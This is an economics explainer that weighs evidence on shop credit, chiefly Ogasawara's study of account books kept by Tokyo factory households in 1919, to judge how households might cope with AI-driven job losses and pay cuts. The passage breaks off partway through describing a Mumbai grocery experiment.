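# Can Evidence on Shop Credit Predict How Households Will Cope with Job Losses and Pay Cuts from AI?

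## What is consumption smoothing, and how is it tested?

Consumption smoothing means keeping spending steadier than income. Households do it by saving in good times and by borrowing or taking help from others when pay falls. In cities where workers had little access to banks, many relied on shop credit. A local retailer let them take rice, fish or charcoal and pay later, usually with no written contract or stated interest. The clearest evidence comes from Ogasawara (2025), *Risk-coping Behaviors in Metropolis*, which used the daily account books that factory workers' households in Tokyo kept in 1919. It found that credit from shops helped them through short dips in the main earner's pay. Employers may now cut jobs and wages as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over part of the work. How well the findings on shop credit can predict households' responses depends on how closely those losses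 resemble the dips that economists have studied, and on what the studies measured.

Economists call an unexpected change in income a shock. An individual shock hits one household and not its neighbours, as when a lathe operator misses a week of work with influenza. A common shock hits many households in a place or trade at once, as when the monsoon fails in a farming village. Either kind can be temporary, like the operator's illness, or permanent, like a lower wage for the rest of a career. A wage cut across a whole occupation that machines have made less valuable would be common and permanent.

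### How much should a household cut back?

Most of this research starts from a theory that Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg, and separately Milton Friedman, developed in the 1950s. Its central idea is permanent income, which *Excess Sensitivity of Consumption to Current Income* (Flavin, 1984) defines as the flow of resources a person can sustain for the rest of their life, given their present wealth and expected earnings. People who dislike sharp swings in their living standard will spend about that amount each year and change their spending only when their permanent income changes.

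Suppose a household loses $1,000 once, and can save or borrow at a real interest rate r of 5 percent. If it takes the whole loss this year, this year is much leaner than all the others. It does better to spend slightly less every year from now on. A cut of x a year for ever has a present value of x(1 + r)/r, so the cut that makes up for a loss L is

x = L × r/(1 + r).

At an interest rate of 5 percent, a household that loses $1,000 in a single year would cut its spending by $48 a year. It covers the other $952 from savings or a loan, and the $48 it cuts in each later year pays the interest on that sum. If the household instead loses $1,000 every year, its best choice is to cut spending by the full $1,000, because with a smaller cut it would have to borrow again each year and its debt would grow without end.

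Most losses lie somewhere between these two cases. Jappelli and Pistaferri (2010), in *The Consumption Response to Income Changes*, set out the more general rule. If a share ρ of this year's loss remains next year, a share ρ of that remainder the year after, and so on, the best cut is L × r/(1 + r − ρ). At 5 percent interest the rule gives these figures:

| Share of the loss that remains a year later | Best yearly cut after a $1,000 loss |
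|---|---|
| None | $48 |
| 30 percent | $67 |
| 80 percent | $200 |
| 95 percent | $500 |
| All of it | $1,000 |

The cut in spending stays small until the loss of income is very nearly permanent, then rises steeply. The right cut therefore depends heavily on whether the old income will come back slowly or never, which a household can seldom know at the time. People with fewer years left to live also need to cut more, because they have less time over which to spread the loss. Hall and Mishkin (1980), in *The Sensitivity of Consumption to Transitory Income*, assumed an interest rate of 5 percent and a loss of which 30 percent carries over each year. They calculated that the best response is to cut spending by 8 cents per dollar lost for someone with 40 years left and 11 cents for someone with 20.

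Losing a job combines a permanent loss of income with a temporary one. Jappelli and Pistaferri list layoffs among the causes of permanent shocks, while Flavin pointed out that a spell of unemployment lowers permanent income by less than it lowers current income. Take a worker on $48,000 a year who spends four months without work or benefits and then accepts a job at 10 percent less pay for good. Income in the first year falls by $19,200, of which $4,800 will recur every year and the other $14,400 is a one-time loss. By the formulas above, the best response is to cut spending by about $5,500 a year, made up of $4,800 for the lower wage and $686 for the one-time loss. In the first year the household must also cover the remaining $13,700 or so from savings or loans, and a household that cannot do so must cut its spending much more.

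### Spending and foreseeable changes in income

Robert Hall turned the theory into a test in *Stochastic Implications of the Life Cycle-Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1978). If people already allow for everything they know about their future income, their spending changes only when they learn something new. Nothing they knew last year, including last year's income, should then help forecast this year's change in spending. To test this, economists regress the change in spending on facts the household already had. A coefficient of zero fits the theory. Economists call it excess sensitivity when spending moves with an income change the household could have foreseen.

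Hall found only an insignificant link between past income and spending in national data. *A Reappraisal of Recent Tests of the Permanent Income Hypothesis* used the same data in logarithms and found that past growth in income did help to predict growth in spending, a result less favourable to the theory. Hall and Mishkin instead followed the food spending of 2,309 American families from 1969 to 1975 and rejected the theory in its pure form. Food spending reacted far more to permanent than to temporary changes in income, but the reaction to temporary changes was still too strong to fit the theory unless families faced interest rates of 10 to 20 percent. The data were consistent with 80 percent of families behaving as the theory describes and 20 percent spending a fixed fraction of their current income.

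A fifth of families might do that because they are short-sighted, or because they plan well but can't carry out the plan. Flavin tried to separate the two explanations by adding the unemployment rate to the equation, as a proxy for the share of people who could neither borrow nor draw on savings. Her estimate of the reaction to temporary income changed greatly, which suggests that lack of credit is an important part of the explanation. She also cited a 1963 Federal Reserve survey in which a quarter of all families had a net worth below $3,000, most of it tied up in homes, cars and businesses. On average, these families held about $300 in liquid assets, stocks and bonds. The unemployment rate is a crude proxy because it moves with much else in the economy, but the survey makes the credit explanation plausible.

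A lack of credit can explain why spending jumps when an expected pay rise arrives, because the household could not borrow against the rise beforehand. As Jappelli and Pistaferri note, however, it cannot explain why spending drops when an expected loss arrives, since a household that cannot borrow can still save in advance. A worker who sees a layoff coming a year ahead therefore needs credit less than one who learns of it on the day, provided that their pay leaves something to save.

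### Spending and a household's own bad luck

Economists use a separate test to find out whether households share risks with one another. The benchmark is full insurance, in which a household's spending does not react to its own income shocks. *Risk and Insurance in Village India* (Townsend, 1994) explains that if villagers shared risk as well as possible, the outcome would be the same as if they pooled all their crops and then divided them. A farmer whose field failed would eat less only to the extent that the village's total harvest had shrunk.

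Townsend tested this on 40 households in each of three poor villages in southern India between 1975 and 1984. Villagers could protect themselves by scattering their plots, storing grain, selling bullocks, borrowing, or asking relatives for help. Studying only one of these methods can mislead, because a family that receives no gifts may be able to borrow. Townsend therefore studied spending, which reflects all of them together. He rejected full insurance as an exact description but called it a surprisingly good benchmark. A household's spending moved with the village average, and its own income, sickness or unemployment had little further influence. In one village the landless were less well protected than their neighbours.

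*Full Insurance in the Presence of Aggregate Uncertainty* (Mace 1991) regresses the change in a household's spending on the change in average spending and on the household's own income and employment, which should not matter under full insurance. *A Simple Test of Consumption Insurance* (Cochrane 1991) rejects full insurance for long illness and involuntary job loss, but not for strikes.

Writers often confuse the excess-sensitivity test with the full-insurance test, but the same household can pass one and fail the other. A worker who suffers an unexpected, permanent pay cut of 10 percent and spends 10 percent less from then on passes the excess-sensitivity test, because Hall's theory predicts that spending will adjust to unexpected, lasting changes in income. The worker fails the full-insurance test because nobody shared the loss. If everyone in a village foresaw a poor harvest, nobody saved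 for it, and all ate less when it came, their households would pass the full-insurance test, since no family suffered more than its neighbours. They would fail the excess-sensitivity test because their spending fell in response to a foreseeable change. The studies of shop credit test full insurance, and their estimates apply only to individual shocks.

### The standard regression

Ogasawara's Tokyo study uses the form that has become standard:

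log c = γ log y + household effect + time effect + error.

Here c is a household's spending and y its after-tax income in the same period. (Ogasawara also controls for family size, which hardly changed in his data.) Because both are in logarithms, γ is the income elasticity of consumption, the percentage change in spending that goes with a 1 percent change in income. It is zero when households are fully protected and one when they have no protection. The Tokyo estimate of 0.36 for all spending means that when a household's income fell 10 percent below its usual level, relative to other households at the time, it spent about 3.6 percent less.

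The time effect is a separate constant for each period, the same for every household. It absorbs whatever affected all of them, such as the steep inflation of 1919 or the New Year festivities. Some studies use average spending instead, as Ogasawara (2020) did for Osaka in *Consumption Smoothing in the Working-Class Households of interwar Japan*. In that test, full insurance would mean a coefficient of one on the growth of average spending and zero on the growth of a household's own income. With only a few dozen households, as in Tokyo, the average is a poor measure of common shocks, and a time effect is safer. Both approaches remove common losses. If AI lowered pay across a whole trade in one town, the time effect would absorb the average loss, and γ would reflect only the remaining differences between neighbours.

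The household effect is a constant for each household, the same in every period. Averaging the equation over time for one household and subtracting the result from the original removes this constant and leaves

(log c − own average) = γ × (log y − own average) + time terms + error.

So if one family takes in about 80 yen a month throughout the survey and another about 50, that gap doesn't affect γ. A fortnight in which the first family took in less than usual does. A loss that began before the survey and outlasted it doesn't affect γ either, because it has already lowered the household's own average. A permanent pay cut halfway through would still enter, as income above the average before the cut and below it afterwards. The Tokyo data can contain few such cases, because they cover ten months, the men were skilled workers who rarely changed occupation, and the one local factory with usable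 records dismissed about 1.5 percent of its workers a month. The Tokyo γ therefore mainly measures reactions to temporary changes in pay.

### What can distort the estimate

γ depends on the length of the period over which it is measured. At 5 percent a year, interest over half a month is about 0.2 percent, so by the formula for a one-off loss, the best response to losing one yen is to spend about 0.002 yen less in each half-month. Any sizeable γ over such a short period is a sign that households lack some means of smoothing. Over longer periods those means run down further, because savings are finite and shopkeepers will extend credit for only so long. The Tokyo estimate for food rises from 0.14 in half-monthly data to 0.29 in monthly data, so an elasticity estimated over half-months cannot simply be used in place of one estimated over years.

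Over short periods, spending can also differ from consumption, since a family that buys a coat in October wears it all winter. Mace used monthly purchases from a large American survey and found support for full insurance. According to *Measuring Consumption Smoothing in CEX Data* (Gervais and Klein, 2008), *On Testing for Full Insurance Using Consumer Expenditure Survey Data* (Nelson, 1994) argued that monthly purchases are likely to overstate changes in actual consumption. Nelson used quarterly spending instead and rejected full insurance.

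Errors in recorded income usually pull γ towards zero, so that households look better protected than they are. If the errors are unrelated to true income,

estimated γ = true γ × V/(V + N),

where V is the variance of true income changes and N the variance of the errors. With errors half as variable as income itself, a true γ of 0.6 shows up as 0.4. Mismatched dates do similar damage. Tokyo factories paid wages in the middle and at the end of the month, and households spent most of the money at once, then lived on the rest. Half-months that follow the calendar put payday at the end of the period, after the spending that the wage was supposed to finance. Ogasawara therefore ran his periods from the 12th to the 26th and from the 27th to the 11th. The unadjusted data gave much lower estimates.

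Correcting for errors in measured income can also bias the results. Dynarski and Gruber (1997) used a second measure of income to correct for errors in the first, and concluded that families smooth variation in the main earner's pay fairly well. Gervais and Klein objected that the American survey records spending by quarter but income only by year. In their analysis, the uncorrected regression makes families look better protected than they are, while Dynarski and Gruber's correction makes them look much less protected than they are. Using an estimate of quarterly income instead, Gervais and Klein still rejected full insurance but found a high degree of smoothing.

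Even under perfect insurance, γ can also be above zero if households differ in their tolerance for risk. Under efficient sharing, more risk-tolerant households bear more of the common risk. If they also choose jobs whose pay moves with the economy, their income and spending will rise and fall together even with full insurance. Using a test that allows for such differences, Shrinivas found that household spending in Indian villages moved nearly one for one with the village average, and that risk pooling fell only a little short of perfect. The Tokyo households are probably similar enough for this to matter less, since nearly all are headed by machinery workers on one island.

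### Why spending reacts at all

Two ideas explain most of the gap between the few cents the theory predicts and the larger reactions in the data. One is the liquidity constraint, which means being unable to borrow or draw on savings when income falls. Jappelli and Pistaferri report simulations by Greg Kaplan and Giovanni Violante of households over their whole lives. Households that could borrow freely cut spending by 5 cents for each dollar of a temporary loss and by 77 cents for each dollar of a permanent one. For households that could not borrow at all, the figures were 18 and 93 cents. Being unable to borrow therefore more than tripled the reaction to temporary losses but raised the reaction to permanent ones by only about a fifth. Shop credit loosens this constraint, but only for the goods the shop stocks and only for as long as the shopkeeper will wait for payment. In theory, then,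 it should help mainly with temporary losses.

The other idea is precautionary saving, money put aside because future income is uncertain. In the buffer-stock model of Angus Deaton and Christopher Carroll, households are impatient to spend but worried enough to keep a reserve, so they aim for a certain ratio of ready money to normal income. A household can draw on its reserve in a bad month, but has to cut spending if the reserve is empty. The reserve also slightly softens a permanent loss of income, because the same savings are larger relative to the new, lower income and the household can spend some of them. In Carroll's simulations, spending changes by about 90 cents for each dollar of a permanent change in income.

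Estimates from real households show the same pattern but differ in size. Blundell, Pistaferri and Preston, in *Consumption Inequality and Partial Insurance*, found that American families were only partly insured against permanent shocks, and that all but poor families were fully insured against temporary ones. Kaplan and Violante (2010) give the insured shares from that study as 95 percent for temporary shocks and 36 percent for permanent ones. Swedish tax records show much larger reactions to temporary shocks. Carlsson, D'Amico and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying the MPC-Liquidity Gradient in High-Quality Data*, used each person's full income history from 2000 to 2007 to separate temporary from permanent shocks, and related both to the growth of spending. People with the least cash on hand adjusted their yearly spending by about 70 cents for each dollar of temporary change in income,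 and those with the most by about 30 cents. Liquid savings, meaning money a household can spend at once, explained most of the difference.

Part of the gap between the Swedish and American results arises because the Swedish spending figures include cars and other durable goods. The Swedish method also infers spending from income and changes in wealth, so it depends on nearly error-free income records, which is a reasonable assumption for tax data but not for surveys. Many earlier studies found no clear link between liquid savings and spending reactions, and Gervais and Klein even found that Americans with large financial assets smoothed less than others. Carlsson and colleagues attribute some of the earlier failures to find a link to imprecise methods, since the older estimator could not detect one in their own data either. But spending followed permanent shocks about one for one at every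 level of cash on hand.

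## What did the study of Tokyo factory households in 1919 find?

Factory families in Tokyo in 1919 had little cash on hand and no public insurance against lost pay. The average postal savings account in their ward held 44.5 yen, less than a skilled machinist earned in a month. Japan did not pass an unemployment insurance law until 1947, and life insurance, including post office policies, did not cover illness. Families could, however, buy on credit from neighbourhood shops and settle the bill on payday. Ogasawara used their account books to measure how far their spending fell when their pay fell, and to find out what made up the difference.

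### The account books

The account books come from Tsukishima, an island of reclaimed land in the Sumida River where most factories made machinery. Iwasaburo Takano, a statistician at Tokyo Imperial University, chose it for a survey that the Ministry of Home Affairs ran from 1918 to 1920. He wanted to study one district "narrowly but deeply", and he considered skilled workers the most genuine type of worker in the city. His researchers lived in a rented house on the island and met every week to review their material. Each family recorded its earnings, spending and shop purchases on credit every day. Hosei University's *Ohara Institute of Social Studies Collection "Tsukishima Survey" Household Survey Original* (2012) quotes entries such as 8 sen for the children (a sen is a hundredth of a yen), 5 sen for fish and 3 yen for clothes.

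Takano's team recruited just over 90 households through factories, schools and the police station. Fifty kept account books for at least a month, and 40 of those books were complete enough to use. Ogasawara digitised these and dropped seven: five covered only one full half-month, one had no income figures, and one lacked the payments for goods bought on credit. The remaining 33 households provide 289 half-months of data, about nine each, between 12 January and 11 November 1919. His monthly data cover 26 households, with 22 in April and four in October.

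The 33 families look much like other skilled workers' families on the island. Nearly all the household heads worked in machinery, like most of the island's factory workers. The average family had 4.3 members, the same as in the 1920 census, and the average head earned 59 yen a month, compared with Ogasawara's estimate of 56 yen for machinery workers in their thirties. But the sample has no people living alone and no unskilled day labourers' families. It also leaves out anyone who would not or could not keep daily accounts for weeks. Takao Kawai, who studied the survey's history, called its representativeness ambiguous.

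The study's main gap for predicting the effects of layoffs is that the books contain almost no job losses. Ogasawara concedes that men who changed jobs may have dropped out of the survey, but replies that dismissals were rare and that families with short and long records were alike in size and make-up. That similarity doesn't show whether men stopped keeping records because they had lost their jobs. And at the local factory's dismissal rate of 1.5 percent a month, one would expect only about two dismissals in 289 half-months, even if nobody had dropped out. (At that rate, about one worker in six would lose his job over a full year, so dismissals were rare only in any given month.) The estimates therefore cover men who kept their jobs while their earnings rose or fell from one fortnight to the next.

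### How far spending fell

Ogasawara estimated the income elasticity of spending with the standard regression, using periods matched to the paydays. The elasticity is 0.433 for all spending and 0.293 for food. With calendar months, the estimates fall to 0.261 and 0.100, and the food estimate is too imprecise to rule out full insurance. Had he used calendar months, he might have concluded that these families ate equally well in good months and bad.

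His main estimates are in the table below. Those in italics are not distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 percent level.

| Spending on | Elasticity, half-months | Elasticity, months |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.358 | 0.433 |
| Food | 0.136 | 0.293 |
| Entertainment | 0.307 | 0.716 |
| Transport | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Gifts | 0.523 | 0.469 |
| Clothes | *0.378* | *0.347* |
| Housing | *0.099* | *0.013* |
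| Medical care and bathing | *0.039* | *0.194* |

If a family with the average monthly income of 77 yen took in 10 percent less in a month, it would have spent about 3 yen less, including about 60 sen less on food. It would have kept paying the rent and going to the bathhouse but cut back on theatre visits, family trips and presents.

Ogasawara concludes that families could protect their food for a few weeks but not for a whole month. The doubling of the food elasticity supports this conclusion, since the gap between the two figures is about twice its likely margin of error. That margin is rough because the monthly sample is a subset of the same families. The rise in the figure for all spending, from 0.358 to 0.433, could be due to chance.

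The figure for all spending is probably somewhat too high because of what the accounts count as income and spending. Disposable income averaged 37.6 yen per half-month, but the head and other family members together earned only about 33 yen. The rest must include items such as gifts, loans or withdrawals from savings. A family that withdrew savings to pay for a wedding would show a rise in both income and spending, although nobody's pay had changed.

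Spending has a similar problem. It averaged 34.5 yen per half-month, but Ogasawara's eleven categories add up to only 26.3 yen. Some of the remaining 8 yen is very likely repayment to shops, because he dropped one household whose missing repayments, he said, made its spending look too low. If so, a family that put off paying its rice bill after a bad fortnight would seem to have spent less, even if it ate the same amount of rice. The food figure would have the same problem if it covered mainly cash purchases, since a family that switched from cash to credit would seem to eat less. Errors in recorded income create a bias in the opposite direction, so the size of the net bias is hard to judge.

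### Where the rest of the money came from

To trace the sources of help, Ogasawara ran a second regression, following one that Marcel Fafchamps and Susan Lund had used for villages in the Philippines:

help received = κ × head's earnings + household effect + time effect + error.

He ran it separately for each source of help, measuring each as a net amount in yen. Net shop credit is the value of goods taken on credit minus repayments to shops, and net savings are withdrawals minus deposits. If a source makes up for lost pay, κ is negative, because more help comes in when earnings fall. He used the head's earnings rather than the family's total income because the total already includes some of the family's responses, such as extra work by the wife.

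In the half-monthly data, net shop credit rose by 12.8 sen for every yen the household head's earnings fell, more than any other source of money. Net gifts brought in 5.2 sen and savings 4.3 sen. Loans, including those from pawnshops, brought in about 2 sen, which is not distinguishable from zero. The earnings of other family members did not change. Wives did regular side jobs such as sewing, but they did not take on more when their husbands earned less. The gifts were mostly seasonal presents and return presents between acquaintances. Since the average family gave away more than it received, the 5.2 sen probably means that families gave fewer presents in a bad fortnight rather than that relatives helped them.

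Together these sources replaced about a quarter of each lost yen, and the family made up the rest by spending less or using cash it had at home.

In the monthly data, the estimate for shop credit falls from 12.8 sen to 1.1 sen, with a standard error of 4.2 sen. The true figure could be zero and is unlikely to be above 10 sen. The estimates for the other sources are also indistinguishable from zero. Ogasawara attributes the lower shop credit figure to customers normally settling their bills once or twice a month, so that a debt run up in one half-month had to be repaid in the next.

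The timing of paydays could also explain both results. Families bought on credit day by day and paid on payday or just after, so repayments were large whenever wages came in. One household's book for February 1919 records purchases from a greengrocer, a fishmonger and a general store during the first two weeks, and payment of exactly those sums on the 15th. At the end of the month it paid the greengrocer and the general store in full but the fishmonger less than it owed. If an employer paid a few days late, one half-month might contain no wage and the next contain two, and the family would repay nothing in the first and twice as much in the second. In the regression this would look like shops lending to a family in trouble, although nobody had lost any pay. Over a month the two halves would cancel out, as they do in Ogasawara's estimate.

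To guard against this, he matched his half-months to the paydays in the books and included time effects, which remove any pattern that all families share. But time effects can't remove a delay at one factory, or a bonus that one man received and another did not. A man with a large bonus may have used it to clear his debts at the shops, which would also make κ negative. In 11 of the 289 half-months, the household had no positive income. These drop out of the elasticities, because zero has no logarithm, but they stay in the credit regression, where they could strongly affect the result.

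The credit records also have an unexplained gap, with families repaying on average about 2.5 yen more per half-month than they recorded buying on credit. Ogasawara suggests that some payments were for older debts. But over nine half-months the excess comes to about 22 yen, twice what the average family spent on food in a half-month. That would be a large starting debt for people who settled every two weeks. More likely, they forgot to record some of their credit purchases.

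He also could not compare families that had shop credit with families that did not, because 29 of the 33 used it. He found no sign that the other four had more erratic earnings, which might have made shopkeepers wary of them, but a comparison with only four households was unlikely to detect a difference. Families in parts of the island with more shops did not rely more on credit, which is unsurprising because anyone could walk from one part to another.

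### Influenza as a test

To avoid these problems, Ogasawara looked at losses of pay with a known cause. The archive includes sheets with the dates of each family member's illnesses. Household heads fell ill mostly between February and May 1919, when influenza was killing people across the city, and they were ill for 5.8 days on average.

He first confirmed that illness cost the households money. Each half-month's wage paid for work done in the previous half-month, so a sick day should lower the next wage and not the current one. As expected, a sick day for the head reduced the next half-monthly earnings by about 2.4 yen, roughly a skilled man's daily wage, and had almost no effect on the current wage. Illness among other family members had no clear effect on the head's earnings.

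The men lost about a full day's wage per sick day, which suggests that they received no sick pay. Ogasawara describes the law differently in his two studies. In his study of Osaka, he writes that the Factory Act of 1916 provided for an allowance during medical leave, and that many factories there paid half the daily wage for up to three months. In the Tokyo study, he writes that the act specified no benefits for illness, and that the island's largest factory recorded no compensation during the epidemics.

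He then used the number of sick days as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the head's pay and affects the outcome only through that pay. The estimate therefore uses only the changes in pay that illness explains, and excludes those caused by late paydays and bonuses. Each sick day lowered earnings by 2.37 yen and raised net shop credit by 1.29 yen. With a single instrument, the estimate is the ratio of these two effects, so shops covered about 55 sen of each yen lost to illness, four times the earlier figure. A man who was ill for the average 5.8 days lost nearly 14 yen, almost half his usual half-monthly pay, and his family owed the shops about 7.50 yen more as a result.

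The same method gives higher elasticities, 0.543 for all spending and 0.355 for food. Ogasawara's main explanation is that the earlier figures mix good fortnights with bad ones, and families may cut spending more after a loss than they raise it after a gain. They might stop the children's pocket money in a bad fortnight but not double it in a good one. At an elasticity of 0.543, a family with average income and spending would spend about 50 sen less for each yen lost. Added to 55 sen of shop credit, that accounts for the whole loss. But if the spending figures include repayments to shops, the sum counts some money twice, because a family that put off a bill would both spend less and owe more.

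The study's main weakness is that only five households recorded any illness. Household heads were sick for roughly 25 days in total, so one or two long illnesses could account for the result. Ogasawara's estimates imply that a sick day reduced a family's half-monthly income by about 20 percent, although a day's pay was only about 6 percent of that income. The most likely reason is that one or two families lost nearly all their income for a fortnight, which raised the average.

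Ogasawara reports a first-stage F-statistic of 13.6 for how strongly the instrument, sick days, predicts lost pay. This is above the rule-of-thumb minimum of 10, so the prediction is strong enough for the method to work, but that does not make up for having so few cases. The usual margins of error are also too narrow when so few households were affected, and even these give a range of about 15 to 94 sen for the amount that shops covered. The direct effect of a sick day on shop credit, 1.29 yen with a standard error of 0.67, just misses significance at the 5 percent level.

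The method also assumes that illness affected shop credit only through pay. Ogasawara reasonably argues that influenza struck regardless of a family's finances. But some families also used credit for the doctor and the pharmacy, so part of the extra 1.29 yen may have paid for treatment rather than replaced wages. He found no rise in medical spending after an illness, which counts against this, although unpaid doctor's bills might not appear in the spending data.

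The two estimates have different faults, but both indicate that shop credit covered part of a short loss of pay. I put more weight on that shared result than on either number, because credit could have covered anywhere from an eighth of the loss to more than half. Both figures are also for a single half-month. Ogasawara's illness estimates do not extend to a full month, so they can't show whether the families still owed the money a month later.

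### Osaka, Bangkok and Indian villages

The Tokyo families were about as exposed to changes in income as other city workers economists have studied. In the Osaka study, Ogasawara estimated an income elasticity of 0.39 for total spending, using monthly budgets that the city collected from 237 factory workers' households between July 1919 and July 1920. As in Tokyo, families protected food and rent better than clothes, furniture and entertainment, whose elasticities were between 0.55 and 0.68. Spending on schooling hardly changed with income, probably because primary school fees were tiny. In a 2020 draft, Ogasawara reported that spending in Osaka reacted six times as strongly to a household's own income as it did in Japan in the 1990s.

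Ogasawara notes that Tokyo's monthly elasticity of 0.43, taken literally, means that its workers were slightly more vulnerable than Osaka's, where the figure was 0.39. The difference is smaller than the Tokyo estimate's standard error, so it gives no reason to think they were. Osaka's workers may even have been more vulnerable. Rearranging the Tokyo data to fit the paydays raised the elasticity there from 0.26 to 0.43, but Ogasawara could not do the same for Osaka because its data are monthly totals. If paydays distorted the Osaka data in the same way, the true elasticity there is above 0.39.

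He also compares both cities with Bangkok, citing Robert Townsend's estimated elasticity of about 0.4 for 1975 to 1990, when average income there was similar to Japan's around 1920. According to the Osaka study, Townsend's estimates for Indian villages were below 0.14, but Martin Ravallion and Shubham Chaudhuri arrived at about 0.5 after correcting for errors in his spending data. The Tokyo study gives only the higher figure. If that figure is right, villagers were no better protected than Tokyo machinists. If the lower one is right, they were far better protected, perhaps because relatives and neighbours helped them more than city people helped each other. The lower figure is more doubtful because farmers eat part of their own harvest, which makes their true consumption hard to record. The Bangkok and Indian data also span a decade or more, compared with ten months in Tokyo, so similar elasticities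 need not mean similar protection.

Osaka's workers seem to have coped with lost income differently from Tokyo's. They drew first on savings. When income fell by one standard deviation, a typical swing, they took in 16 yen from withdrawals and gifts, which the survey recorded together. That was about half the average balance a factory worker had in a savings bank, so two such months would have nearly emptied it. Families that usually saved little also borrowed, mostly from pawnshops, and their wives and older children earned more when the father earned less. Of these responses, Ogasawara found only a small contribution from savings in Tokyo.

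Part of the contrast between Tokyo and Osaka may be real. Tsukishima had no savings bank, and factory workers made up 60 percent of pawnshop customers in Osaka, against about 16 percent for manufacturing workers in Tokyo. The Osaka survey also extended into the recession that began in March 1920, when families' individual gains and losses were unusually large. But the two surveys recorded different things. Osaka's counted only money from lenders such as pawnshops as borrowing and had no entry for goods bought from shops on credit, so Ogasawara could not have seen whether workers there ran up bills with their grocers in a bad month, as Tokyo's did. The finding that shop credit was the main help in a bad fortnight therefore rests only on the 33 Tsukishima households.

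## Why do shopkeepers sell on credit, and what limits how much they lend?

The Tsukishima account books show what families owed the shops, but not what shopkeepers gained by selling on credit, so Ogasawara used two later surveys of Tokyo retailers. The city government surveyed 3,892 small and medium businesses in early 1930, and the city's chamber of commerce surveyed 939 retailers in 1935. Both surveys came more than a decade after the household books and after the great earthquake of 1923. Ogasawara argues that they still describe the same system, because the city's mix of industries and its typical family had changed little by 1930.

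### How shop credit worked in Tokyo

Rice differs little from shop to shop, and in 1935 a Tokyo rice dealer had on average 8.5 rivals within about 330 metres. If he cut his price, they could do the same the next day. Credit gave customers a better reason to stay, since a family with a running bill came back to pay it and bought more while there. Shopkeepers also knew that customers liked credit. A 1924 retailers' textbook explained that it made budgeting easier and flattered people by marking them out as regulars.

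Regular trade also made lending safer. A grocer who saw a family every few days could learn where the husband worked, when he was paid and whether he had settled the last bill, so the grocer could lend without a contract or a pledge. Because he collected on payday, he noticed missed payments early and could stop supplying goods before the debt grew large.

Some customers never paid, and Ogasawara infers that shops covered these losses through their prices, because one family whose payments in February 1919 exactly matched its purchases was apparently charged no interest. A shop that loses 5 percent of its sales to bad debts must charge about 5.3 percent more to take in the same money. If cash customers pay the same prices, everyone who pays is covering the debts of those who don't, much as policyholders pay for one another's claims. But Ogasawara's inference rests on one household's purchases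 in one month, and he had no figures comparing prices at shops that lent and shops that did not.

The 1935 survey covered 326 shops in the trades that matter most for food and fuel:

| Trade | Share of sales on credit | Share of sales to regular customers | Rivals within about 330 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 71.5% | 73.1% | 8.5 |
| Firewood and charcoal | 78.4% | 51.1% | 8.6 |
| Fish | 56.1% | 64.6% | 5.0 |
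| Fruit and vegetables | 34.2% | 45.4% | 6.2 |

(The original credit figure for firewood and charcoal is missing, so Ogasawara averaged the figures for small, medium and large shops.)

Rice and fuel dealers had the most rivals and sold the most on credit, and the 1930 report attributed the spread of credit sales to competition. Ogasawara tested the link by splitting each trade into small, medium and large shops. Within a trade, shops with one more rival nearby made about 3.4 percentage points more of their sales on credit. The link is twice as strong if he ignores differences between trades, but some of that is probably due to the goods themselves, since rice cost more than vegetables and families were more often short of the cash for it. The test uses only twelve averages, so it gives modest support to the competition explanation.

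Nearly all dealers had bad debts, but the losses were usually small. In 1930, 155 of the 157 rice dealers surveyed sold on credit. Of the 111 who gave a figure for their losses, one reported none, 59 reported 1 percent of sales or less, and 38 reported between 2 and 5 percent. Fuel dealers did worse, with 15 of 49 losing more than 5 percent. Since rice dealers made roughly 70 percent of their sales on credit, a loss of 5 percent of all sales would be about 7 percent of what they lent. The other 44 rice dealers who sold on credit gave no figure, and their losses may have been larger if they kept poorer records.

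Ogasawara concludes that regular customers could have at least a month's credit without interest. The evidence for the month is indirect, since it is how long retailers usually had to pay wholesalers. That deadline may also have limited how long shopkeepers could wait for payment. A dealer who had to pay for his rice within a month could wait three months for a customer's money only if he had savings. Small shops still depend on credit from wholesalers. In a market in Shillong, in north-east India, researchers found some lending in almost three quarters of the trading links they recorded between wholesalers and retailers, according to the business school Chicago Booth.

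### Shop credit today

In India, more households borrow from shops than from any other source. In late 2022, 30.2 percent of households owed money to a local shop and 11.9 percent to a bank, according to *Where do Indian households borrow money from?*, a bulletin from CEDA, a research centre at Ashoka University. The share owing money to shops was 34.8 percent in the countryside and 20.9 percent in cities. Another CEDA bulletin, *Why do Indian households borrow money?*, reports that 89 percent of households that borrowed for everyday spending did so by buying on credit from shops.

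The national survey behind these numbers is a rough guide. Its estimate of the share of households in debt to shops rose from 11 percent in early 2018 to 24.8 percent a year later, and habits are unlikely to have changed that much. The survey also found nobody in Delhi who owed money to a shop, although the first bulletin cites a 2015 study in which poor families in Delhi's slums bought food on credit from local grocers.

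About a quarter of adults in Kenya seem to borrow from shopkeepers. *Credit trends in Kenya in 2024* (Wanyoike, 2025) reports that 25 percent of borrowers do, second only to the 28.9 percent who use a state loan fund. But the Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey* (2024) reports the same 28.9 percent as a share of all adults, so the 25 percent is probably a share of all adults too.

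Shop credit survives partly because a shop's knowledge of its customers is hard to copy. *A Bank on Every Corner* (Ehrlich and Nigam, 2024) studies an app that Indian shopkeepers use in place of a paper ledger. The data cover about 30,000 firms and 300,000 customer accounts in one district of Rajasthan. Customers typically run tabs for two weeks or a month, much as in Tokyo. Shops lend little at first and more as they see who pays, and customers stay longer with shops that lend. Small shops lend more than large ones. Ehrlich and Nigam think this is because small shops are better at finding out who is reliable and at enforcing repayment.

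Shops share almost no information with each other about how reliably customers repay. A customer who has paid every bill for five years is unknown to the grocer in the next street, and so will find it hard to switch shops. Ehrlich and Nigam argue that this gives the first shop some monopoly power. A worker who moves to another town after a layoff also cannot take this reputation along. Ehrlich and Nigam's sample probably leans towards better-organised shops, since many Indian shopkeepers keep no written records.

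### An experiment in Mumbai

Shops that lend may differ in many ways from shops that don't, so comparing the two cannot show the effect of credit itself. Alp Sungu, Layane Alhorr and Kartik Srivastava therefore ran an experiment, described in *Between Trust and Trade*, an article from the Wheeler Institute at London Business School. They worked with 26 grocery shops in a poor settlement in Mumbai, where most residents are migrant workers and the average income is about $0.75 a day. An assistant with a handheld scanner in each shop recorded whether each purchase was for cash or on credit, and the data covered over 750,000 transactions by more than 12,000 customers.

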